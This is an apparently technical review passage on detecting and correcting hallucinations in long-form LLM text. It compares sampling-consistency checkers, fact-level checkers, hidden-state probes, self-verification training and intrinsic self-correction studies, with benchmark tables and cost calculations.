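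| Entailment | 92.5 / 91.2 | 45.2 / 48.1 | 66.1 / 71.6 | 74.1 / 78.8 |
| Prompt | 93.4 / 93.6 | 53.2 / 65.3 | 67.1 / 73.1 | 78.3 / 85.9 |

Using Wikipedia instead of the model's own samples improved the entailment and prompt scorers, which can use the content, on nearly every measure. The simpler scorers did about as well with either. They measure surface similarity, so they can't tell "born in 1931" from "born in 1938" very well whichever text they read, and better evidence helps them little. Word counting did much better with the samples, because one Wikipedia paragraph is too short to give useful word counts.

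The exception is the first column, where the reference made almost no difference even to the prompt scorer. Spotting a sentence with an error is fairly easy when 73% of sentences have one. The reference helped much more with finding invented sentences in a mixed passage, where the prompt scorer gained 12 points, and with recognising true sentences, where it gained six. A corrector needs both abilities because it has to change the bad sentences in a partly correct passage and leave the good ones alone.

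The experiment may understate the value of retrieval because an opening paragraph omits most of what is true about a person, and a full article should help more. It may also overstate that value, because the team gave the scorer the right page, which a real system would have to find. Using the reference also took far less computation, with eight comparisons for an eight-sentence article instead of 160 and no extra samples to generate.

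### Errors the model repeats

If the scorer always judges correctly whether a sample supports a claim, SelfCheckGPT's expected score is 1 − p, where p is the probability that a fresh sample supports the claim. The score doesn't measure whether the claim is true. A wrong birthplace that the model gives in 90% of its samples scores about 0.1, so it appears to be correct, while a real but minor award mentioned in 20% of samples scores about 0.8 and appears to be made up.

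More samples don't help with this. The score varies around 1 − p with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

which for p = 0.5 is 0.22 with five samples and 0.11 with 20. Extra samples give a more exact estimate of how often the model repeats itself, and the wrong birthplace still scores 0.1.

A model is likely to repeat an error across samples when its training text is consistently wrong or out of date. A model trained mostly on pages written before a company changed its chief executive would presumably name the old one every time. Samples also leave out true details, because a short biography has room for only some of the facts the model can produce.

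*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how common these two failures are. It split the GPT-3 articles into 5,488 separate facts, and GPT-4o labelled each fact by whether the subject's Wikipedia biography supported it. The paper's checker used Llama 3.1 70B to compare facts with samples, and flagged a fact when more than about 30% of the samples failed to support it.

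| | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,783 facts that Wikipedia supports | 951 | 832 |
| 3,705 facts that it does not | 175 | 3,530 |

Only 175 of the unsupported facts (4.7%) passed, meaning that roughly 70% or more of the samples agreed with them. Some of these may well be true facts that the biography leaves out, so the real rate of repeated errors could be even lower. But the checker passed so few facts overall that these 175 make up 16% of everything it passed. False alarms were much more common. The checker flagged 47% of the supported facts because too few of GPT-3's samples agreed with them. SelfCheckGPT did worse when the team adapted it to single facts, flagging 68% of the supported ones.

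At those rates, the checker would perform very poorly on a good draft. If the draft had 38 true claims and two false ones, the checker would on average catch both errors but also flag about 18 true claims. The example is a little unfair because Sawczyn and colleagues chose the 30% threshold to suit articles in which two-thirds of the facts were unsupported. A sensible user would set it higher for a better draft, though that would also let more errors through.

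GPT-3 is an old model, and we have no equivalent count for a 2026 one. The rate of repeated errors could be higher or lower in a newer model. A model that has learned more facts needs to guess less often, so it should make fewer errors that vary from sample to sample. It would still repeat errors learned from its training text, and these would make up a larger share of the total. If so, sampling consistency would become less useful as models improve, even if the number of repeated errors did not rise.

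### Drafts with fewer errors

Sawczyn and colleagues also built a second test set, FavaMultiSamples, from 460 answers that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had given to a wide range of factual requests. Only 22% of its 5,660 sentences contain an error, so it is a better guide to how scorers perform on drafts that are mostly right. SelfCheckGPT's prompt scorer, run with Llama 3.1 70B, scored 93.6 on WikiBio against a random baseline of 73, but 46.9 on FavaMultiSamples against a baseline of 22. It closed about a third of the gap between the random baseline and a perfect score on FavaMultiSamples, compared with three-quarters on WikiBio. The entailment scorer fell further, to 32.6.

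The lower error rate probably explains only part of the drop. The version of GPT-3.5 that had written some of the answers was no longer available, so the team drew the samples for those answers from a later version. Manakul and colleagues had gotten poor results using other models' probabilities, so some of the drop may come from comparing one model's draft with another model's samples. Many of the answers also contain lists, and a draft and a sample can both give good lists of examples without sharing any items.

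Mathematics is another hard case for the method. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025; later renamed *SelfCheck-Eval*) tested a set of detectors on WikiBio and on answers to problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The detectors did worse on AIME. Raw scores for finding wrong answers can obscure the drop, because 861 of the 998 AIME answers were wrong and a random scorer would get 86. A score of 93 would be three-quarters of the way from chance to a perfect score on WikiBio, but only halfway on AIME.

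Consistency is probably a poorer guide here. A model that misreads a problem or applies the wrong formula can easily repeat the error in every sample and reach the same wrong answer. On a problem near the limit of its ability, it may find the right answer in only a few samples, so the correct samples look like outliers. Majority voting, which picks the most frequent final answer, has the same weakness. Comparing sentences adds another problem, because two correct solutions can use different methods, and the sentences in one may not support any in the other.

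When a model reasons at length before answering, a detector can compare the reasoning in its samples as well as the final answers. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* argues that checks on the final answer often miss errors and contradictions in the reasoning that led to it, and introduces RACE, a detector that compares both. RACE is better suited to catching reasoning that changes from sample to sample than a mistaken step that the model repeats every time.

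### From flagged sentences to flagged facts

SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, so a reviser has to work out which part of a flagged sentence is wrong. FactSelfCheck scores individual facts. A language model lists the people, places and other entities in the draft, then the relations between them, and then turns each sentence into three-part facts such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). The WikiBio sentences yielded about three facts each.

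Sawczyn and colleagues tried three ways to score a fact against the samples. In the text version, a model checks whether each sample supports the fact. The other two versions first convert every sample into facts of the same form. In one, a model checks whether the sample's facts support the draft's fact, and the other, the frequency version, counts the samples that contain an exact match. When the fact scores were combined into sentence scores, the method showed no clear advantage over SelfCheckGPT. On WikiBio, the text version scored 92.5 and SelfCheckGPT scored 93.6. For single facts, the text version scored 93.4, against 86.2 for SelfCheckGPT, which had to give each fact the score of the sentences it came from.

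The extra detail requires many more model calls. The table gives the number of calls for U sentences, N samples and K facts, and then for a typical WikiBio article with eight sentences, 20 samples and 23 facts. The figures exclude the 20 calls that write the samples.

| Method | Model calls | Typical article |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt scorer | U × N | 160 |
| FactSelfCheck, frequency | 2 + U + N | 30 |
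| FactSelfCheck, text | 2 + U + K × N | 470 |
| FactSelfCheck, model compares extracted facts | 2 + U + N + K × N | 490 |

The frequency version costs the least because it needs no model to make the comparisons. It scored lowest of the three on WikiBio, at 88.5, but highest of any method at finding false sentences on FavaMultiSamples, at 48.5. It is therefore a reasonable default when money is short, though exact matching probably fails whenever a sample expresses the same fact through a different relation.

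To test whether finer-grained detection leads to better correction, the team had GPT-4o revise the GPT-3 articles without retrieval. In one condition, it received only the original prompt and the article. In the others, it also received a list of either flagged sentences or flagged facts. GPT-4o then checked every revised sentence against the subject's Wikipedia biography.

| What the reviser saw | Supported sentences | Unsupported sentences | Declined to correct |
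|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 23% | 74% | 4% |
| Article and flagged sentences | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Article and flagged facts | 31% | 64% | 5% |

Sawczyn and colleagues report a 35.5% improvement from flagged facts, relative to the first row. The absolute improvement was eight percentage points, and nearly two-thirds of the revised sentences still lacked support. Min and colleagues also saw a small gain when they told ChatGPT which of its facts were false.

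The gain may not come entirely from using finer units. The fact-level checker also raised far fewer false alarms, so the reviser received a more accurate list as well as a more detailed one. A fairer test of detail alone would give the reviser the same correct labels, once by sentence and once by fact. The team also picked the flagging thresholds for both methods on the test articles. The comparison between the methods should still hold, but both may look slightly better than they would on new text.

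The table also has no row for the unrevised articles. Human annotators had found 27% of the original sentences accurate, which is higher than the 23% that GPT-4o judged to be supported after revision without flags. The two figures come from different judges using different criteria, so they don't show whether revision without flags helped or did harm. GPT-3 wrote the drafts, Llama found the errors and the much stronger GPT-4o fixed them, so this isn't strictly self-correction. GPT-3 would probably have done worse at revising its own work.

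### Resampling while the model writes

One early mistake in a draft can lead to several others, a problem known as snowballing. If a model wrongly calls someone a painter in its first sentence, it is likely to go on to invent exhibitions. A reviser working on the finished draft may then correct the profession but leave the exhibitions in place. Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, try to prevent snowballing by checking each segment before the model writes the next. If a detector judges a segment unreliable, the system discards it and the model writes another, so later text builds only on segments that have passed.

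The framework, SHARS, accepts any detector, including one that searches the web. The version that the team tested uses semantic uncertainty, a relative of the SelfCheckGPT score. The general technique is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing and measure how evenly they spread across the groups. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

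which is 0 when all the samples agree and log 5, or about 1.6, when five samples give five different answers. Li and colleagues modified the technique to suit long texts.

They report that SHARS substantially reduces hallucinations while keeping the text at least as informative. Informativeness matters here because a system that rejects doubtful sentences could otherwise reduce hallucinations by keeping only bland ones. Papernotes' *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, a third-party summary, reports a gain of about 20–26% in factual precision on FActScore. If that is right, it is a large gain for a method that uses no outside information.

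The cost depends on how often the detector rejects a segment. Suppose it draws k samples to judge each attempt and rejects a share a of the attempts. The expected number of calls per segment is then

(1 + k) ÷ (1 − a)

With five samples and a quarter of attempts rejected, each segment takes eight calls, or 64 for an eight-sentence biography. On an obscure subject, where the detector might reject three-quarters of attempts, the count rises to 24 per segment and 192 in all. These figures are illustrative and exclude any calls needed to group the samples by meaning. SelfCheckGPT can make its 160 judgments at the same time, but here each segment must be finished before the next can begin. A practical system also needs a limit on attempts, because a model that hasn't learned a fact may never produce a version that passes.

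Resampling can replace a bad segment with a good one, which flagging alone can't do. When the detector is based on the model's own samples, resampling also favours whatever the model says most consistently. An error the model repeats is likely to pass the check on the first attempt, and every later segment then builds on it.

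## How well a model can judge claims from memory alone

Chain-of-Verification and SelfCheckGPT both combine several model outputs to reach a verdict on a claim. A simpler test is whether a model can tell if a single claim is true using only what it learned in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a task. The checker receives a claim such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and estimates the probability that it is true. It can't search or see the prompt or passage that the claim came from, and the claim may have been written by a person or any model. These rules exclude sampling consistency, because a checker can't draw new samples without the original prompt.

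The team compared 18 methods on nine collections of claims, using three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini). They also tested GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, for comparison.

### Asking, word probabilities and hidden states

The most direct method is to ask the model whether a claim is true. The prompt contains ten worked examples, a warning that a small error in a date makes the whole claim false, and an instruction to give a short explanation followed by TRUE or FALSE.

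Other methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of a given claim. The simplest multiplies these to get the sequence probability, on the assumption that false statements get lower probabilities. But a true sentence with an unusual name or odd phrasing also gets a low probability, so more elaborate methods try to separate uncertainty about the fact from uncertainty about the wording.

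The remaining methods use the model's hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers train a small classifier on these numbers to distinguish claims they know to be true from claims they know to be false. The language model itself doesn't change. As with VeriFY, the labels come from outside the model.

Vazhentsev and colleagues' own method, INTRA, is of this kind. It works as follows:

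1. The language model reads the claim as if it were its own reply to the instruction "Generate true statement".
2. At each layer, INTRA takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all the tokens. It learns in training which tokens deserve more weight.
3. A linear classifier turns each layer's average into a probability pₗ that the claim is true.
4. INTRA puts these probabilities on a common scale, written q(pₗ), and adds them up with learned weights βₗ and a constant b:

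score = Σ βₗ q(pₗ) + b

The sum covers only the middle third of the layers, which for Llama means layers 11 to 22. These layers gave an average ROC-AUC of 77.7 across the nine collections, compared with 65.3 for the earliest layers, 68.0 for the last ones and 74.4 for layer 16 alone. ROC-AUC is the probability, as a percentage, that a method rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

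INTRA's training claims came from PopQA, a set of questions about people and things that range from famous to obscure. Llama answered the questions, an automatic check marked the answers right or wrong, and a larger model turned each answer into a sentence. The PopQA test claims use different subjects and question templates from the training claims.

### Results by kind of claim

The table gives ROC-AUC for Llama 3.1, except in the last column, which is for GPT-4.1. "Asking with search" adds the top five Google snippets to the prompt.

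| Claims | Sequence probability | Asking | INTRA | Asking with search | GPT-4.1, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, many on rare subjects | 78.2 | 72.8 | 89.3 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Written by people, in English | 67.4 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| Written by people, in 25 languages | 53.5 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| From long texts by a Mistral model | 69.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 72.7 | 87.0 |
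| From long texts by Llama on rare subjects | 70.0 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 |
| City and country, from a template | 95.8 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Average of all nine collections | 71.6 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.0 |

Existing methods judge template claims about cities almost perfectly, but high scores on these claims are a poor guide to performance on other kinds. One classifier, the mass-mean probe, scored 99.9 on the city claims and 56 to 57 on claims from long texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that researchers have designed methods around these widely used template datasets.

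INTRA's best result is on PopQA, where it led in all five popularity groups, from the most obscure subjects to the most famous. About three-quarters of the PopQA claims seem to be false, so a classifier could do well by learning that obscure subjects usually go with errors. INTRA's lead within each group suggests that it learned more than that. Still, this is the collection it trained on, and its advantage mostly disappears elsewhere. Leaving out PopQA gives these averages for the other eight collections:

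| | Llama 3.1 | Ministral | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 74.9 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| INTRA | 76.2 | 71.1 | 67.6 |
| Asking with search | 78.3 | 78.5 | 76.4 |

Asking the model directly worked better than INTRA on unfamiliar kinds of claims for two of the three models. INTRA's main advantage there is speed. It took 56 milliseconds per claim on one graphics processor, compared with 250 for asking directly and 950 for asking with search.

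In other languages, asking the models whether a claim was true worked about as well as guessing, partly because they declined or failed to give a usable answer for up to 58% of non-English claims. Among the five languages with enough claims to compare, four different methods came first, and the best scores ranged from 59 for Portuguese to 71 for Romanian. Language may not be the only problem. These claims came from professional fact-checkers, and claims written by people are probably harder to judge than "X was born in Y" in any language. Llama also did poorly on human-written claims in English.

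For long texts, the team checked whether a claim's position mattered. Asking and INTRA each did better at some positions, but neither got steadily worse toward the end. False claims also did not become steadily more common toward the end, unlike in the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied.

Judging claims one at a time also requires claims that make sense alone. Before the tests, the team discarded claims that were too vague or depended on context, such as "He rose to international fame." These made up 21% of all claims and 55% of those from the Mistral texts. A system that checks a real draft can't discard such claims, so it has to rewrite them or supply context. In *Long-form Hallucination Detection with Self-elicitation*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that splitting a text into isolated statements loses the relations between them. Their detector carries forward the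 model's own thoughts about earlier statements to help it judge later ones.

### The gap between memory and search

Vazhentsev and colleagues report that INTRA matches the search baseline on ROC-AUC and beats it by three points on PR-AUC, but both results hold only for Llama. Averaged over the three models, search leads on ROC-AUC by 77.5 to 73.3, and the two methods are level on PR-AUC.

Most of the benefit from search came on the two collections of claims written by people, where it added 11 to 22 points over asking the model alone. A search for a claim that fact-checkers have already investigated may turn up their verdict, which would make search look better than it would be on a fresh draft. Five snippets provide little evidence, though, and a system that read whole pages should do better. Search also added 12 to 15 points on PopQA for Ministral and Phi-4-mini but nothing for Llama.

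The choice of model mattered more than whether it used search. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 from memory, ahead of all three small models with search. Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1 with search. They also didn't test any of the stronger models released since, so these figures probably understate how well a current model can judge claims from memory.

For a checker that can only answer TRUE or FALSE, ROC-AUC equals (1 + r − f) ÷ 2, where r is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The score therefore gives the difference between the two rates, but not either rate by itself. Llama's 73.8 on its own long texts means that r exceeds f by about 48 percentage points. If GPT-4.1 also gave only TRUE or FALSE, its 81.8 means a difference of about 64 points. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, its catch rate would then be 74%. At those rates, on a draft with 38 true claims and two false ones,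 GPT-4.1 would catch about 1.5 errors and flag about four true claims.

### Self-Known and Self-Unknown

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, measured the two rates separately, under different names. They split biographies into claims, labelled each one as supported or unsupported by Wikipedia, and asked the model that had written the biography to judge it. The Self-Known score is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct, and the Self-Unknown score is the share of unsupported claims that it judges incorrect. In the terms used here,

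r = Self-Unknown and f = 1 − Self-Known

Tu and colleagues plot each model's scores without printing the values, and they give only one summary figure. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, all leading models in early 2024, had Self-Known scores of only about 50% on average. That is a false-alarm rate of about 50%, so a model would wrongly flag about 19 claims in the draft with 38 true ones. They describe the Self-Unknown scores only as well above zero. Tossing a coin would score 50% on both measures, so the models' judgments were useful only if their Self-Unknown scores were clearly above 50%.

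The wording of the question explains part of this poor result. Using ChatGPT biographies that people had already labelled, the team compared three prompts:

- The prompt states the claim and asks whether it is true or false.
- The prompt turns the claim into a question with a proposed answer, such as "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?" and "American", and asks whether the answer is true or false.
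- The prompt gives the same question and answer but adds the option "None of the above".

Asking about the claim and asking about the proposed answer gave similar scores. When "None of the above" was an option, ChatGPT stopped endorsing many supported claims but rejected almost no more unsupported ones. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that ChatGPT had not been sure of those supported claims, and they included the option for all the other models. The option may make the question a stricter test of knowledge, but it makes a model worse at checking claims, because it raises the false-alarm rate and helps catch almost no more errors. The models might well have done better with a plain true-or-false question.

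Comparing the models is also difficult because they wrote about different people. Claude 3 Opus declined 42% of the biography requests, GPT-4 declined 12%, and Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, declined 0.4%. If a model declines the hardest requests, its remaining claims are easier to judge.

The team also derived a formula that links the two scores to factuality, the share of claims that are supported. With r and f substituted, it is

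factuality = (1 − r) ÷ (1 − r + f)

The derivation assumes that the share of claims the model calls correct equals the share that are correct, which means that false alarms and missed errors are equal in number. The formula closely matched the human labels for ChatGPT, but other models may not meet this condition. A model that called every claim correct would have r = 0 and f = 0, and the formula would give it a perfect factuality score. The assumption also means that the formula links a higher catch rate to lower factuality. Tu and colleagues found that pattern, but the reason could simply be that models say "incorrect" more often when a text contains more errors.

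When models wrote biographies with Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the texts had fewer unsupported claims, but Self-Known scores were much lower. Tu and colleagues suggest that the models rejected accurate statements because the facts came from the passages and the models had never learned them. If so, self-checking could damage a draft that a model wrote from good sources.

### Training a model to check itself

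VeriFY, by Altinisik and colleagues, trains a model to question its own answers instead of adding a classifier. The training examples come from TriviaQA, whose training set has 87,622 questions with known answers. The model being trained supplies all the answers, while a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes the verification questions and decides whether the first and revised answers agree. The team tried nine kinds of verification question, including rewording the original and asking it in reverse, and used the best four. Of the kinds tested alone, rewording worked best.

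VeriFY keeps only training examples where the first answer was right and the revised answer agreed with it, or where the first answer was wrong and the revised answer disagreed. This makes the lesson clear, but it excludes wrong answers that the model repeats, so the model gets no training in catching them.

Errors fell sharply, especially for small models. Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers fell from 40.8% to 17.5%, while its right answers fell from 58.5% to 54.4%. The table below shows approximate rates calculated from the published counts. The catch rate is how often the trained model declines questions the original model failed, and the false-alarm rate is how often it declines questions the original model answered correctly. Knowledge probing, a simpler method, trains a model to refuse questions it previously got wrong.

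| | VeriFY (catch / false alarm) | Knowledge probing (catch / false alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% / 11% | 67% / 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49% / 6% | 67% / 17% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63% / 15% | 87% / 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% / 11% | 76% / 21% |

Knowledge probing catches more errors but also withholds about two to three times as many right answers. In both families, the larger model raises fewer false alarms under either method. These rates are for short trivia answers, which are easier to check than claims in prose. Even at VeriFY's lowest false-alarm rate, 6%, checking the draft with 38 true claims and two false ones would flag more than two true claims for each error caught.

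Training examples made by one family of models worked poorly for another. Gemma 2 9B correctly declined only 1.3% of questions when trained on examples from Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 11.2% when trained on its own. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that different families represent uncertainty differently. The result supports the view that VeriFY teaches a model to act on its own uncertainty, since a general lesson about which questions are hard should have transferred more easily.

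### What training can't change

Training can improve how well a model uses the information it has stored. Llama scored 72.8 on PopQA when asked for a verdict and 89.3 with INTRA, so its hidden states held information about truth that its verdicts didn't reflect. But if a model never learned someone's birth year and rates 1931 and 1938 as equally likely, no classifier can reliably pick the right one from its hidden states. At most, training can teach the model to flag either year, which raises a false alarm whenever the draft is right.

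Many of these missing facts are easy to find. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of short factual questions, is meant to measure memory only, because models score close to perfect once they can use tools such as search. Other facts are hard to check even with outside sources. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then compared a random sample of claims with Wikipedia and selected web pages. The evidence supported 68.4% of the claims and could not settle 30.5%, leaving about 1% that it contradicted. A judgment from memory would be most useful for the unsettled claims, but nobody can measure its accuracy on them without known answers.

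An answer from memory can also be wrong because the fact changed after training. Altinisik and colleagues tested VeriFY on the November 2025 release of FreshQA, a set of questions whose reference answers are updated as the world changes. VeriFY training raised the share of Gemma 2 9B's attempted answers that were right from 50.0% to 58.2%, which left about four in ten wrong. On TriviaQA, the share rose from 77.8% to 88.4%. FreshQA also includes questions about facts that don't change, so outdated facts don't explain the whole gap between the two benchmarks. Still, a system that searches only when the model's confidence is low would not look up an outdated fact that the model recalls with high confidence.

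## What tests of self-correction without external feedback found

To correct itself, a model has to judge its own claim and then write something better. By 2023 several papers had reported that models could do both on their own, with large gains on maths and general-knowledge questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced those gains to flaws in the experiments. They introduced the term intrinsic self-correction, and researchers still dispute their conclusion.

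### Answer, review, answer again

The method uses three prompts. The first is the question itself. The second asks the model to review its answer and report any problems, and the third repeats the question with the review included. A second round repeats the last two steps, for a total of five model calls.

In the earlier experiments, researchers checked each answer against an answer key and stopped the revision as soon as the model got it right. Revising with such an oracle label can correct wrong answers with no risk of spoiling right ones. Huang and colleagues ran the tests with and without the key on three datasets: GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life; and HotpotQA, which the models answered closed-book, meaning without any documents to consult. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

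| | First answer | Revised, with answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

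An answer key alone can raise accuracy substantially. CommonSenseQA gives five options per question, so a program can use the key to rule out a wrong answer and guess again. Two such guesses would fix half the errors on average. This would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning, close to the 89.7% it reached in the test. GPT-4 would rise from 82.0% to 91.0%, compared with the 85.5% it reached by reviewing its answers.

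GPT-4's drop in accuracy on GSM8K follows from how accurate its first answers were. When Huang and colleagues tested it on 200 of the problems, it got 191 right and nine wrong. Revision could therefore raise its score only if it corrected wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. With the answer key, GPT-4 fixed four of the nine. If it also fixed four without the key, it must have spoiled 17 right answers to finish at 89.0%.

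Of the three tests, HotpotQA is the closest to checking facts from memory, and neither model improved on it. GPT-4's score fell from 49 to 43, but this could be chance because the test had only 100 questions. Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of their analysis of changed answers for this reason.

### How much the wording of the review matters

GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA seems to result more from a leading instruction than from poor judgment. In an example from Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues' *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), the model was asked where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". Told to "find problems" with that answer, it pointed out that snakes also live in forests. Then, told to improve the answer, it switched to "tropical forest". When it was given a neutral request to verify the answer instead, it kept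 "field".

Neutral wording prevents much of the damage, at least in better models. Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. With the best version, accuracy after two rounds fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, a net loss of one question in 200 on each test. With the same prompt, Llama 2 lost about 20 percentage points on each.

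Liu and colleagues argue that self-correction raises accuracy instead of lowering it when the prompt is neutral and the temperature is 0. Temperature matters because the model's verdict on its own answer is also sampled. A model that gives 80% probability to the verdict "correct" will reject the answer one time in five at temperature 1, and never at temperature 0. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, since Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature 0 and both lost accuracy.

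The gains that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 on 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions were also tiny. When the model was prompted to reason before its first answer, it scored 75.92%. Reviewing that answer raised accuracy to 76.00% (one more right answer) if the model gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49% (seven more) if it gave its reasons first. When the model was not prompted to reason before its first answer, it lost seven right answers by reviewing with the verdict first and gained seven by reviewing with the reasons first. That gain brought its accuracy to 75.92%, the same as when it reasoned before its first answer and did no review, so the review may simply have added the reasoning missing from the first answer.

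### Debate against majority voting

Reviewing an answer takes extra model calls, which could also be used in simpler ways. One form of review is debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. An earlier paper reported large gains from debate on 100 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 problems and compared debate with majority voting among independent attempts.

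| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Voting and debate both improved on the 76.7% scored by a single answer. But nine votes beat two rounds of debate by 5.2 points, or about 69 problems, and the second round of debate did not improve the score. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works as a kind of vote in which the models count the answers themselves, less accurately than a program would.

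Voting needs short answers that a program can match, so it can't be applied directly to a biography. The closest equivalent would be to generate many drafts and keep only the claims that recur across them. The Chain-of-Verification tests did not include this baseline.

### First prompts that left something out

Huang and colleagues also found that some gains came from a poor first prompt. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model criticises and rewrites its own output several times. In one of the method's tests, the model had to write text containing a given set of words, and the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues reran this test, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 over seven model calls. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and applying Self-Refine to the result lowered the score to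 75.1.

Kamoi and colleagues made this a general rule in their survey. To show that a model can correct itself, an experiment has to start from the best answer the model could have given with the same information. Any instruction in the review prompt therefore belongs in the first prompt too. The rule also applies to search, which a system could use before drafting. Many of the positive results came from experiments that broke this rule. Some studies of harmful language asked for harmless text only at the revision stage. In parts of Self-Refine, the worked examples in the first prompt even showed the wrong kind of output.

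After setting aside such experiments and those with oracle labels, a survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a prompted model improved its own answers on general tasks, and it identified feedback as the bottleneck. Training can partly address this, but most of the successful projects trained on more than 100,000 examples of feedback. The survey also cautions against reading too much into the negative results, because most studies requested feedback with very simple prompts and a better-designed critique might do better.

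### From lists to long-form text

Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks where checking is clearly easier than answering. Some of these tasks have an explicit test, such as writing a sentence that contains five given words or combining four numbers to make 24. Others have answers that can be split into separate items. Their example is the lists of politicians in the Chain-of-Verification paper, where the model can check each name separately.

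The exception does not cover most claims in a biography, even though a biography can also be split into separate claims. The list was easy to check both because its items could be separated and because the questions about the politicians' birthplaces were easier than the request for the list. For most claims in a biography, the checking question is no easier than the original task. If the draft says that an architect was born in 1931, the checking question asks for her year of birth, which the model already had to recall when it wrote the sentence.

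How well a model can check a claim without retrieval depends on the claim. It can check a statement that someone co-founded a company by asking who founded the company, which it may know better. A statement that someone was the first woman to win a prize is harder to check than to write, because the checker needs to know all the earlier winners. Dates in a draft can contradict each other, and a model needs no stored facts about the person to notice a graduation date earlier than the birth date. A biography probably contains some claims of every kind, with plain names, dates and places the most common.

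The experiments on factual claims fit this account. Chain-of-Verification improved Llama's biographies mainly by removing unsupported facts, and it barely helped with molecular formulas. The list exception therefore seems to extend to long-form text mostly for deciding what to delete, and much less for finding the correct replacement.

*Illusions of reflection* (2025) gives some further reason to doubt self-correction. It examines whether models that reflect on a failed attempt at an open-ended task repeat the same failure, and reports systematic failures in their reflection. The task isn't factual writing, so the findings apply only indirectly to biographies.

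### Checkable tasks and newer models

The best recent evidence for self-correction comes from tasks of the kind that Kamoi and colleagues exempted. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models with no tools or answer key. One task, SAT, gives the model a long list of conditions such as "x1 is true or x2 is false" and asks for true and false values that satisfy them all. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them only requires going through the conditions.

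All five models improved significantly on the 234 SAT problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rose from 75.64% to 93.59%, and Mistral Large from 34.62% to 64.96%. On the other tests, the gains were smaller or the results were mixed. Stav and colleagues report the share of all answers that changed from wrong to right and the share that changed from right to wrong. The correction rate below is the first share divided by the share of first answers that were wrong, and the corruption rate is the second divided by the share that were right.

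| Corrected / spoiled | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 20% / 38% | 12% / 77% |
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 12% / 35% | 10% / 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 1% | 22% / 7% | 11% / 8% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57% / 1% | 24% / 25% | 27% / 23% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 9% / 0.5% | 25% / 3% | 16% / 27% |

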